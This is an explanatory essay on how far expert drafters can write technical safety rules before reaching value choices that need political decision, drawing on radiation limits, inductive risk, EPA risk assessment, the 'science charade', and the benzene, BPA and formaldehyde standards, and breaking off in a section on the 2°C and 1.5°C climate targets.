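# How much of AI safety regulation scientists can write, and how much has to be negotiated politically

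## Which parts of a technical rule are facts and which are choices

A technical rule states a requirement in scientific or engineering terms, such as a maximum dose of a chemical, a design standard for a reactor or a test that a product must pass before sale. Few legislators know enough to write such rules, so they often rely on an expert drafter, a specialist such as a scientist or engineer who writes a rule that a political body then adopts, changes or rejects. In AI regulation, for example, independent experts drafted the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models).

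People disagree about how much of the rule-writing to delegate to specialists. Specialists usually understand a hazard better than the politicians who vote on the rules, which is the case for delegating more. But specialists have no special authority over the value choices in a rule, which evidence alone cannot settle because they depend on what people care about and how much.

A radiation limit from the early years of American nuclear power shows the mixture. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors in the United States, originally allowed a nuclear installation to expose groups of people nearby to an average of up to 170 millirems a year, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg reported in *Science and trans-science* (1972). (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, an older unit of radiation dose.) Whoever sets such a number has to answer four questions, knowingly or not:

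1. Which harms count? The limit might guard against cancer, against mutations that parents pass to their children, or against damage to wildlife. This one is also an average over a group, so one heavily exposed person need not breach it.
2. How likely are those harms at a given dose?
3. How much risk is acceptable? A limit above zero may leave some people worse off, and somebody has to decide how many are too many.
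4. Who must prove what? A company that wanted a reactor licence had to give a licensing board "reasonable assurance" of public safety. A different rule could have made the objectors prove danger.

Experiments bear directly on the likelihood of harm. They inform the other three answers but don't settle them, because no measurement shows whether a mutation in a grandchild matters as much as a cancer today. The 170-millirem limit shows where it becomes difficult to have scientists estimate the likelihood and politicians decide the rest.

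### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Weinberg started from high-dose experiments on mice, in which 30 roentgens of X-rays (for this purpose, about 30 rem) doubled the rate of spontaneous mutation. Nobody had measured the effect at the doses that the limit allowed, so he scaled it down in proportion. A dose of 150 millirems, close to the limit, is one two-hundredth of 30 rem, so by that scaling it would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. He put the number of mice needed to detect that increase directly at about 8 billion at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million at 60 per cent, a level few scientists would accept.

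The number of animals needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many animals. Raising the dose about thirtyfold, to 5 rem, would reduce the number to some 10 million mice, but the experimenters would still have to extrapolate from mice to people. If they found no effect, they could conclude only that any effect is probably smaller than some amount, not that there is none.

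Scaling down in proportion relies on the linear no-threshold assumption that harm is proportional to dose and no dose is free of risk. On a graph, this is a straight line from the high doses, where there are data, down to zero. Weinberg had doubts about this assumption. Indirect experiments suggested that the response to low doses of X-rays was quadratic (proportional to the square of the dose), though he called them suggestive, not definitive. A purely quadratic curve through the same doubling point would put the effect of 150 millirems at 0.0025 per cent, 200 times lower than the straight-line estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve at doses where nobody can observe it, and a regulator who adopts the straight line is partly choosing whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the harm.

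Weinberg called questions like this one trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. He described three kinds. Some would cost too much to answer, such as the effects of very low doses or the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Others concern subjects too variable to predict firmly, above all the behaviour of particular people. For example, no social science could have told President Kennedy what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. The third kind concerns what is worth doing, such as which branch of science to fund first. These are hardly questions of fact, so they fit Weinberg's definition badly, and it is clearer to call them value choices.

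A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out another ambiguity. Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. If an answer is coming, the sensible rule may be a provisional limit with a date for revision. If none is coming, waiting for more research amounts to deciding to leave things as they are.

Weinberg wanted different institutions to handle different parts of a dispute. In the American debate over a supersonic airliner, he thought scientists could settle by their usual methods whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. At the time, they could only partly answer whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer. For that question he favoured formal adversary hearings, like those for a reactor licence, where opposing experts face cross-examination before a board that must decide.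 Whether to build the airliner at all was a matter for politics, because people disagreed about what it was worth. Weinberg thought a scientist's main duty in such debates was to say where science ends, and that his colleagues were bad at this. In the bitter argument over low-level radiation between the scientists Gofman and Tamplin and most of the nuclear profession, for example, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

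Hearings did not settle the argument over the 170-millirem limit. It became much less contentious when engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the limit allowed and regulators began to lower the limit accordingly, though nobody had answered the original question. In a later paper, summarised in a US National Academies volume, Weinberg proposed another way to avoid the question. He suggested that for hazards that also occur in nature, regulators need to worry about man-made exposure only when it exceeds the natural background. That rule would be workable, but it is a value choice about acceptable risk, and someone who thinks that every added risk needs a justification has no reason to agree to it.

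Adversary procedures worked less well than Weinberg had hoped. Sheila Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, followed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through its first two decades. The agency was often a party to the dispute, which made its scientific judgement look subordinate to its policy. Hostile questioning also forced it to spell out its assumptions in ever more detail, which gave opponents more to challenge.

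### How much evidence is enough

Even where experiments are affordable, someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision makes value judgments part of science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want far more assurance that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians face the same decision when they pick a significance level. The common choices of 5 per cent and 1 per cent are conventions, and the choice between them can't be derived from the data.

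The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) revived the argument and applied it to research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. Researchers can wrongly conclude that it does or wrongly conclude that it doesn't, and the two errors harm different people.

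| Error | What researchers conclude | What is true | Likely effect on the rule | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | The dose causes cancer | It does not | Stricter than necessary | Industries that must comply |
| False negative | The dose does not cause cancer | It does | Too lax | People exposed to the chemical |

In a given experiment, researchers can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. A larger or more accurate experiment reduces both, but it costs more, and a two-year cancer study on only 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

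Rudner had concentrated on the final verdict, but Douglas showed that similar choices come up much earlier, where policymakers are unlikely to see them. Regulators came to depend on a study of rats dosed with dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists re-read the rat liver slides twice, in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and counted four votes out of seven as "consensus". Their reading led Maine to relax its regulation. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer protects the public at industry's expense, and counting them all as harmless does the reverse. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not have removed the problem, because liver damage visible on the slides showed which rats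 had received the higher doses.

The choice between dose-response curves had larger effects. The Dow study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal one extra cancer in a hundred animals. The lowest dose produced no visible effect, which fitted equally well with a threshold below which dioxin is harmless and a line on which the risk reaches zero only at zero dose. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

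In her view, values help decide how much evidence to demand, but they are not evidence themselves, so wanting a result to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. She also sees no need for moral judgement where the chance of error is negligible or where an error would affect nobody outside the laboratory.

### Whether scientists can leave the choice to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, as Rudner had claimed, then scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The hypothesis that the batch is clean does not specify whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet to pet monkeys, and the two uses call for different degrees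 of confidence.

Let *p* be the probability that the batch is clean, *B* the benefit of a clean dose and *H* the harm of a contaminated one, and count not vaccinating as zero. Someone who picks the action with the higher expected value will vaccinate when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose the harm to a child counts as 999 times the benefit, and the harm to a monkey as 9 times. The doctor then needs *p* to be above 0.999, while the vet needs it to be above only 0.9. If *p* is 0.99, the vet should vaccinate and the doctor should not. Both can decide correctly if a scientist reports that probability, but one of them will be misled if the scientist only declares the batch safe or unsafe.

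Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which may also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

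Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) defends value-free scientific advice without requiring numerical probabilities. Betz wants advice to be value-free because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals, and they lose that power if a few experts have already built their own goals into the findings. Scientists who are unsure can hedge instead of choosing. They can give a range, report what follows under each of several models, or state only that an outcome is possible given what they know. If necessary, they can weaken a statement until it is as secure as the facts everyone relies on in practice, such as that plutonium is toxic. Betz based this approach on the guidance about expressing uncertainty that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gives its authors.

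Douglas had already objected in a 2009 book that a scientist must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is itself accurate enough. Betz thinks that a sufficiently hedged statement avoids this problem. He is probably right in a narrow sense, since "we do not know" is hard to get wrong, but such a statement is of little use. Matthew Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that hedging makes a claim more certain but less informative, and that scientists need values to decide how to balance the two. He adds that researchers make too many small decisions in reaching a result to refer them all to others, and the rat-liver slides support this. In his reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John disputes that the climate panel avoids such choices. Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science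 advisers cannot avoid them either, for practical reasons that include the form in which they must communicate their results.

According to Brown, there is now a near consensus against the value-free ideal among philosophers who specialise in the subject. However, Michał Sikorski defends the ideal and lists several others who have recently viewed it more favourably.

An expert advising a minister can give a range, such as 5 to 500 millirems, but an expert drafting a rule has to write a specific limit. Drafters can still do much of what Jeffrey and Betz ask by offering the political body several versions, each with an estimate of what it would prevent and cost. If they deliver only one number, they have made the choice themselves, even if they carefully describe the uncertainty in an annex.

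### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators tried to build the division between fact and choice into their procedures. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the "Red Book", is the standard reference. This report by the National Research Council, the National Academies' body for advising government, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be, while risk management decides what to do about the estimated risk, including how much of it to accept. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, stated the ideal more strictly that year, saying that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only" (quoted in the magazine *Regulation*, 1991). The Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still described current practice as consistent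 with the Red Book's scheme.

The Red Book acknowledged more openly than Ruckelshaus that risk assessment itself involves policy choices. Assessors constantly have to go beyond their data, for instance when they use tumours in rats at high doses to estimate cancers in people at low ones. Each step requires an inference, and the science often permits several. The National Academies committee said that policy choices as well as scientific judgements may influence which one assessors choose. It called these choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the broader social and economic decisions of risk management.

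Its report discussed a partial remedy, the inference guideline, which states explicitly and in advance the method assessors will use when the data are inadequate. A guideline might specify the mathematical model for extending results from high doses to low ones. This lets an agency choose once and in the open, before it knows which company will gain or lose, but the agency is still making a choice. Brian MacGillivray defended value-free risk assessment in 2019. Hicks, Magnus and Wright replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

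Jasanoff went further and questioned whether there is a fixed line between science and policy. She compared passages of the Red Book that are in tension. In one, the committee asks agencies for a written assessment that clearly distinguishes its scientific basis from its policy basis. In another, it warns that judgements still have policy implications when a scientist makes them. The committee also declined to move assessment from the regulatory agencies to a central scientific body, which strict separation would seem to require. In Jasanoff's account, agencies, companies, legislators and scientists negotiate where science stops and policy begins, with their own interests in mind.

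The EPA's handling of its "cancer principles", the assumptions it used to identify carcinogens, is good evidence for her view. When the manufacturer of the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane asked the agency to have the National Academy of Sciences review the principles, the agency stressed that they were policy. But in the proceedings to withdraw the same two pesticides, it asked the judge to recognise the principles as facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls presenting a policy choice as a scientific finding the "science charade". In 1991 the White House budget office, which wanted less regulation, made the opposite move and denied that extrapolating from test animals to humans had any accepted scientific basis.

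The distinction between facts and choices is still useful. A reactor builder and an opponent of nuclear power would get the same result from the arithmetic behind the 8 billion mice, though they may well disagree about whether half a per cent more mutations is tolerable. But Jasanoff's history undermines the habit of classifying a judgement by the profession of the person who made it. In 1990 a committee of 45 experts, most of them scientists, ranked environmental problems for the EPA under the agency's Science Advisory Board. They wrote that subjective values always will, and should, influence such rankings. The report was nevertheless widely taken for a scientific reassessment of the agency's priorities, largely, according to Jasanoff, because an independent scientific body had produced it.

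## Toxic chemicals: how a safe dose is set

Regulators have used much the same procedure since the 1950s to limit chemicals in food, water and workplaces. Most of the steps are simple arithmetic, so it is fairly easy to see where the evidence is not enough to set the limit and somebody has to choose.

### From a rat study to a daily dose

Suppose a company wants to sell a new food preservative. Toxicologists feed groups of rats 0, 5, 15 or 50 mg of it per kilogram of body weight every day for two years. The rats on 15 mg develop liver damage, while those on 5 mg look no different from the untreated ones. The highest dose without observed harm is therefore 5 mg/kg a day.

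The regulator then divides this dose by uncertainty factors, usually 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. The result is 0.05 mg/kg a day, or 3.5 mg a day for an adult weighing 70 kg. The EPA calls this a reference dose, and European bodies usually call it an acceptable or tolerable daily intake. If nobody has tested whether the preservative harms unborn animals, the regulator may divide by a further 10 for the missing data, which lowers the adult's limit to 0.35 mg a day.

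The highest harmless dose is a poor starting point in some ways. It has to be one of the doses the experimenters happened to pick, and small studies tend to give higher values because they miss effects that larger ones would detect. A company that tests fewer rats may therefore get a more generous limit. Many agencies now prefer a benchmark dose for this reason. Statisticians fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that raises the share of animals showing the effect by a fixed amount (often 10 per cent) over the untreated group, and use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval. Small studies have wide intervals, so they lead to stricter limits under this method.

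| Step | In the example | What evidence contributes | What remains a convention or value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as harm | Liver damage | What changed in the animals | Which changes are bad enough to count |
| Find the starting dose | 5 mg/kg | The results at each dose | The size of the benchmark effect and the confidence level |
| Go from rats to people | Divide by 10 | Comparisons between species, for some chemicals | The default when there are none |
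| Allow for differences between people | Divide by 10 | Studies of human variation, for some chemicals | How sensitive a person the limit should protect |
| Allow for missing tests | Divide by 10 | Which tests are missing | How heavily to penalise a gap |

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the hundredfold margin for food additives in 1954. They meant it to cover differences between species and between people, illness, and the chance that several additives might reinforce one another. They described 100 as a good target, not an absolute yardstick. Other toxicologists later split it into two factors of 10, and then in 1983 Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara of the EPA collected data that gave those factors some support. The data suggest that 10 is usually enough, but they don't show that it is a better choice than 8 or 15.

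Toxicologists later split each tenfold safety factor into two factors of roughly three, one for how quickly the body absorbs and clears a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. Good data on either can replace the default value for that factor.

Expert drafters made nearly all of these choices, and political bodies mostly accepted them without voting on the numbers. One exception is the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, in which the US Congress required an extra factor of 10 to protect infants and children from pesticides, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

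### Carcinogens and the one-in-a-million target

American regulators have generally treated carcinogens differently. Under the linear no-threshold assumption, every dose carries some risk, so they choose a level of risk and calculate the corresponding dose.

Suppose 5 mg/kg a day is now the benchmark dose at which 10 per cent more rats develop tumours. A straight line from that point down to zero has a slope of 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02 per mg/kg a day. If the target is one extra case of cancer per million people over a lifetime, the permitted dose is 0.000001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.00005 mg/kg a day. (This leaves out the usual adjustment for the size difference between rats and people.) A 70 kg adult may take in 0.0035 mg a day, a thousandth of the 3.5 mg that the threshold method gave from the same starting dose.

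The target level of risk has no basis in biology. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute suggested treating a risk of one in 100 million as virtually safe. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in meat, but settled on one in a million in 1977. If risk is proportional to dose, that change makes the permitted dose a hundred times larger.

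Nobody can check whether a limit meets the target either, for the same reason that nobody could test Weinberg's low doses of radiation. The result therefore depends on the choice of curve. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, cites estimates for the same exposure to the sweetener saccharin that differed more than a millionfold depending on the curve, from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million.

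Wagner took formaldehyde, a gas used in glues, plastics and wood products, as an example of how scientific and policy steps alternate. She imagined an agency trying to find the concentration in drinking water that would cause cancer in one person in a million.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Should all tumours in the test animals count, or only malignant ones? | Mostly policy |
| How many tumours do high doses cause? | Science |
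| Which curve predicts the effect of low doses? | Policy, choosing among curves that fit scientific theory |
| How much more sensitive are people than the animals? | Policy; regulators often assume 100 times |
| How much water does an adult drink a day? | Science |
| How much of the chemical does the body absorb? | Science supplies the possible models, and policy selects one |

A real assessment contains dozens of such questions. The policy choices are scattered among the scientific ones and look just like them, so finding them takes scientific training. This complicates any plan to have politicians make the value choices while experts supply the facts, because the politicians need the experts to identify those choices.

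### The science charade

Wagner argued that American agencies had exaggerated the part science played in nearly every toxic standard since the late 1970s, to avoid answering for the policy choices. She distinguished three forms of this charade by how deliberate they are.

In the unintentional form, officials see a technical problem and hand it to the agency's scientists. Some scientists keep looking for answers that don't exist, and the standard never appears. Others fill the gaps with their own values and mistake the result for science. When the EPA set its air standard for lead in 1978, for example, it chose 30 micrograms per decilitre as the safe level of lead in blood, although levels up to 38 were equally plausible. It cited "prudent health policy" without explaining what that involved. The political scientist Shep Melnick concluded that 30 appealed partly because it was a round number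 25 per cent below the previously recognised threshold.

In the intentional form, senior officials know they are making a political choice and disguise it. Wagner's main example is the EPA's 1979 standard for ozone, a component of smog. The evidence was compatible with any limit from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. Douglas Costle, who ran the agency, chose 0.12 as a compromise between White House economists and his own health officials. He later told an interviewer that the number was "a value judgment". The published explanation contained 15 pages of scientific justification and four sentences on economic impact.

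In the premeditated form, officials decide first and then assemble the science to support their decision. Wagner thought this had happened when the EPA considered whether to regulate formaldehyde.

Agencies present policy choices as science mainly because they fear the courts. Judges had overturned rules that agencies openly justified on policy grounds, but they tended to defer to scientific expertise. Technical language also keeps the public and interest groups at a distance, and it lets scientists inside an agency make policy with little oversight. Sometimes the law itself requires agencies to hide their policy reasons. In the ozone case, Wagner acknowledged, the EPA's lawyers may have advised it to give only scientific reasons. Costle could hardly have published his real ones, because the Clean Air Act, as a federal court ruled in 1980, did not allow the EPA to consider costs when setting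 such standards.

Wagner blamed the charade for part of the long delay in setting standards. By 1987 agencies had issued less than 15 per cent of the standards that science-based laws required. She calculated this by dividing the number of standards and other regulatory actions under five federal laws by the number of toxic substances that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment considered serious candidates for regulation. Over equal periods, agencies completed about three times as many standards under laws that required the best available or affordable technology, because they didn't have to work out a safe dose first. Science-based rules were slow, but these figures don't separate the delay caused by the charade from the delay caused by the difficulty of the science.

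She proposed reforms for Congress, the agencies and the courts. The main one would legally require agencies to separate the science in a standard from the policy, and judges would review whether they had done so accurately. In its mildest version, an agency would have to disclose how certain the science is and how much each policy choice affects the result. An agency that admitted to a value choice would then be safer in court than one that hid it. But judges would have to decide where science ends and policy begins, and Jasanoff's history of the EPA suggests that the parties would fight over that too.

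### The reverse charade

Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, replied from the industry's side. James Conrad was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, though he wrote in his own name. He agreed that Wagner's charade was widespread and harmful, but complained that agencies and campaigners also do the opposite, exaggerating the limits of science so that agencies can regulate using cautious default assumptions and safety factors.

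Conrad found an example in Wagner's own article, which said that science cannot settle whether a carcinogen has a threshold, so policy must. He thought this was becoming untrue. Researchers can now use measurable quantities to model how a chemical moves through the tissues of a rat and of a person, and so replace part of the default factor for differences between species. Gene chips can show which genes a chemical switches on or off at doses too low to produce visible tumours. Some questions that looked trans-scientific in 1995 were becoming ones that science could answer.

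Conrad also criticised a report, written by staff at two policy centres, that recommended a "quiet time for science" in heated disputes until politicians had defined the problem and set goals. He asked what would happen if the science later showed that the political decision had been wrong. He accepted, however, that deciding what level of risk to call safe is always a policy choice.

His employer had an interest in the argument, because default assumptions are usually cautious and replacing one with data often raises the permitted dose. That does not make him wrong, since defaults are meant to be replaced when something better is available. Wagner's definition also allows for this, because she counted a question as trans-scientific when scientists were seriously split, and they can later come to agree. He and Wagner still differ on how much evidence it should take to replace a cautious default.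 Better models will not settle that, because it is a question of inductive risk.

### Benzene: a court asks for a number

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that the industry could technically and financially meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent.

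The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit left a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to choose a point between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. The agency needed substantial evidence for the size of the risk, he said, but its judgement of what was significant would be "based largely on policy considerations".

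Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, since OSHA could not act until it had enough data. Justice Rehnquist voted with Stevens, but for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed a hard political choice to an agency by telling OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible".

OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. Among 1,000 workers exposed for their whole working lives, it estimated about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia at 10 ppm and about 10 at 1 ppm. The court's demand delayed the limit by nine years without changing it, but it made OSHA quantify the remaining risk. Ten deaths per thousand is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million target that regulators often use for the general public.

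OSHA and the EPA also drew different conclusions from the same studies of people exposed to benzene, according to the legal scholar Howard Latin, whom Wagner cites.

### Bisphenol A: two panels, a thousandfold difference

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, set the tolerable daily intake of BPA at 0.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. In the same month Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which had access to largely the same studies, proposed 200 nanograms per kilogram. For a 70 kg adult, EFSA's limit is 14 nanograms a day and the German one is 14,000.

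Most of the gap comes from the first step, deciding what counts as harm. EFSA's panel relied on an increase in T helper 17 cells, a type of immune cell, in mice. It converted the benchmark dose for this effect to an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, then divided by 50. The panel got 50 by multiplying 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences between people, and 2 because it thought it more likely than not that some other harm began at a still lower dose. The result was 0.16 nanograms per kilogram, which it rounded to 0.2.

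The German institute did not accept that an increase in these cells is harmful, because nobody had shown that it leads to disease in people. It based its safe dose on damage to sperm production in male rodents, which appears at much higher doses. EFSA held that the cells play a part in inflammation and that acting on an early warning is prudent.

Further research could show how often such an increase leads to illness. Until it does, somebody has to decide whether an unexplained change in the immune system is enough to act on. Two groups of scientists decided differently. When EFSA and a national body disagree on a substantive scientific question, EU law requires them to resolve it or publish a joint document setting out the contested points, and in this case they published one. This is close to what Wagner wanted, except that neither body had to say which parts of the disagreement were about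 values. The European Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

### Formaldehyde under two administrations

Conrad claims that science can settle whether a carcinogen has a threshold. The recent history of formaldehyde is a test of that claim, and it also shows what happens when the government changes during an assessment.

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the EPA concluded that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. Its *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* gives irritation from short exposures as the main reason, and also cites skin contact and cancer from long-term inhalation. For irritation, the agency started from 0.5 ppm in the air and applied an uncertainty factor of 3. For cancer, it used a linear estimate from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), its main toxicity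 assessment programme.

A year later, under the Trump administration, the agency proposed a different calculation. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) starts from 0.3 ppm, uses an uncertainty factor of 1, and includes no separate estimate for cancer. The agency reasons that formaldehyde irritates the eyes and nose at lower concentrations than those that damage tissue and eventually lead to cancer, so a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer.

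The smaller uncertainty factor outweighs the lower starting point, so the acceptable concentration in effect rises from about 0.17 ppm to 0.3 ppm. The EPA divides the starting point by the concentration that people breathe, and sees a possible risk if the result is smaller than the uncertainty factor. For a worker who breathes 0.2 ppm, the old calculation gives 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, which indicates a risk because it is below the old factor of 3. The new calculation gives 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, which doesn't indicate a risk because it is above the new factor of 1. Workers in five categories of use, including recycling and laboratory chemicals, would no longer face an inhalation risk by this measure. The agency kept its overall finding of unreasonable risk, partly because of skin contact.

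Both calculations rely on the same studies, published between 1983 and 2013, in which volunteers breathed formaldehyde in test chambers, so the change did not come from a new experiment. Scientists had also criticised the old approach before the election. In 2023 the EPA's Human Studies Review Board advised that a limit based on irritation needs no uncertainty factor for differences between people. In 2024 another group of outside advisers, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, criticised the IRIS cancer estimate and reported that most of the information presented to it supported a threshold. The 2025 draft therefore has scientific support. According to EPA (2025), staff had also followed political instructions in the 2024 evaluation, because officials under Biden had directed them to use the IRIS values.

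But the chemicals committee had suggested a factor of either 1 or 3, and the Biden-era agency had used 3. A National Academies panel reviewed the draft IRIS assessment in 2023 and criticised parts of the analysis, but found that the evidence supported its conclusions on hazard and risk. Expert bodies are divided, so the threshold question still counts as trans-scientific by Wagner's definition.

EPA's reading of the volunteer studies can also be questioned. The agency states that nobody saw effects at constant concentrations of 0.5 ppm or below. But according to its own table of results, volunteers in one of the four studies reported discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm after the first two hours. In another, hypersensitive people reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with short peaks of 0.6 ppm. A factor of 1 leaves no margin for people more sensitive than the volunteers, and whether to leave one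 is a value judgment.

The agency decided against further peer review because the draft carried out the recommendations of earlier reviewers. Those reviewers had never assessed the combination of 0.3 ppm and a factor of 1. Agency specialists did the arithmetic. *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (Bohaty, 2025), written by the supervisor of a risk assessment branch, applied the two values the agency had announced. The memorandum went up through the heads of both the risk assessment and the risk management divisions, whose functions the Red Book had tried to keep distinct.

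The American Chemistry Council praised the draft as more scientifically rigorous. The Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that the draft assumes zero cancer risk below a threshold and would severely underestimate the danger. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in September the agency's website still listed the memorandum as a draft.

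The change of government therefore affected which experts the agency followed and how much caution it added where they disagreed, but not the measurements themselves. Wagner cites Mark Rushefsky's finding of the same pattern in American guidelines on cancer risk between 1976 and 1984, which looked entirely scientific but shifted predictably from one administration to the next.

In 2026 the agency extended the approach to other chemicals. In February the American Chemistry Council's president called for the government to "eliminate IRIS once and for all" (Bloomberg Government, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026). On 27 April David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, told staff to review every decision that relied on IRIS values. In his memo he cited complaints that the programme had estimated hazards too conservatively (Harvard Environmental & Energy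 Law Program, *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values*, 2026). How cautious to be is a value judgement, and a new government may legitimately want less caution than the last one. But the memo's test is whether an IRIS value "represents best available science" (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). This makes a disagreement about caution look like one about scientific quality, much as Wagner described.

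Environmental scientists told ProPublica that the review could extend to long-settled standards, such as those for arsenic in drinking water and lead in paint. State and tribal regulators who had adopted IRIS values now have to decide whether to keep them or work out their own, so neighbouring states may have different safe doses for the same chemical.

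## Climate targets: from scientific assessment to 1.5°C

Expert drafters chose most of the numbers in chemical regulation. In climate policy, governments negotiated the best-known numbers, 2°C and 1.5°C, and relied on scientists mainly to work out what those numbers implied.

### How 2°C became the target

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which they still negotiate every year. They agreed to keep greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not define "dangerous", specify that level, or give a method for finding it.

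The idea of limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures came from comparisons with past climates. In 1995 the German government's Advisory Council on Global Change took the highest global average temperature of the recent geological past, about 16.1°C, and added half a degree as a margin of tolerance. This gave a ceiling of 16.6°C, which was 1.3°C above the temperature at the time and roughly 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The 16.1°C was an empirical estimate, but adding half a degree was a value judgment about how far to go beyond known conditions. EU environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit in 1996. It entered the Copenhagen Accord, a political deal between governments, in 2009, and the members of the UN climate convention formally adopted it over the next few years.

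By then many people took 2°C for a scientific finding. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) described it as a political consensus about what policymakers had considered achievable and tolerable, and wrote that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". That is true of the IPCC, but too strong as a claim about every scientific body, given the German council's calculation and National Geographic's report that several international scientific panels suggested the limit in the early 1990s. Still, none of these other bodies had shown that warming is safe up to 2°C and dangerous beyond it.

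There is no known global threshold at which warming becomes dangerous. According to Knutti and colleagues, very hot days become about six times as common in a world 1°C warmer and more than 20 times as common at 2°C. Damage therefore grows quickly with warming, while the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the target gets lower. Risk also varies widely from place to place. If governments accept an average level of risk, people in the worst-affected places will live with far more than that, but the world has probably already passed the limit that would avoid every local danger. Knutti and colleagues compare choosing a target to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads.

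Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, took the opposite view, arguing that the 1.5 to 2°C range reflected the latest science. They were particularly worried about tipping points, such as the loss of an ice sheet, where a little extra warming causes a large and lasting change. Knutti and colleagues accepted that tipping points may exist, but noted that scientists know more about the consequences of crossing them than about how much warming it would take. That uncertainty is a good reason for cautious people to want a low target.

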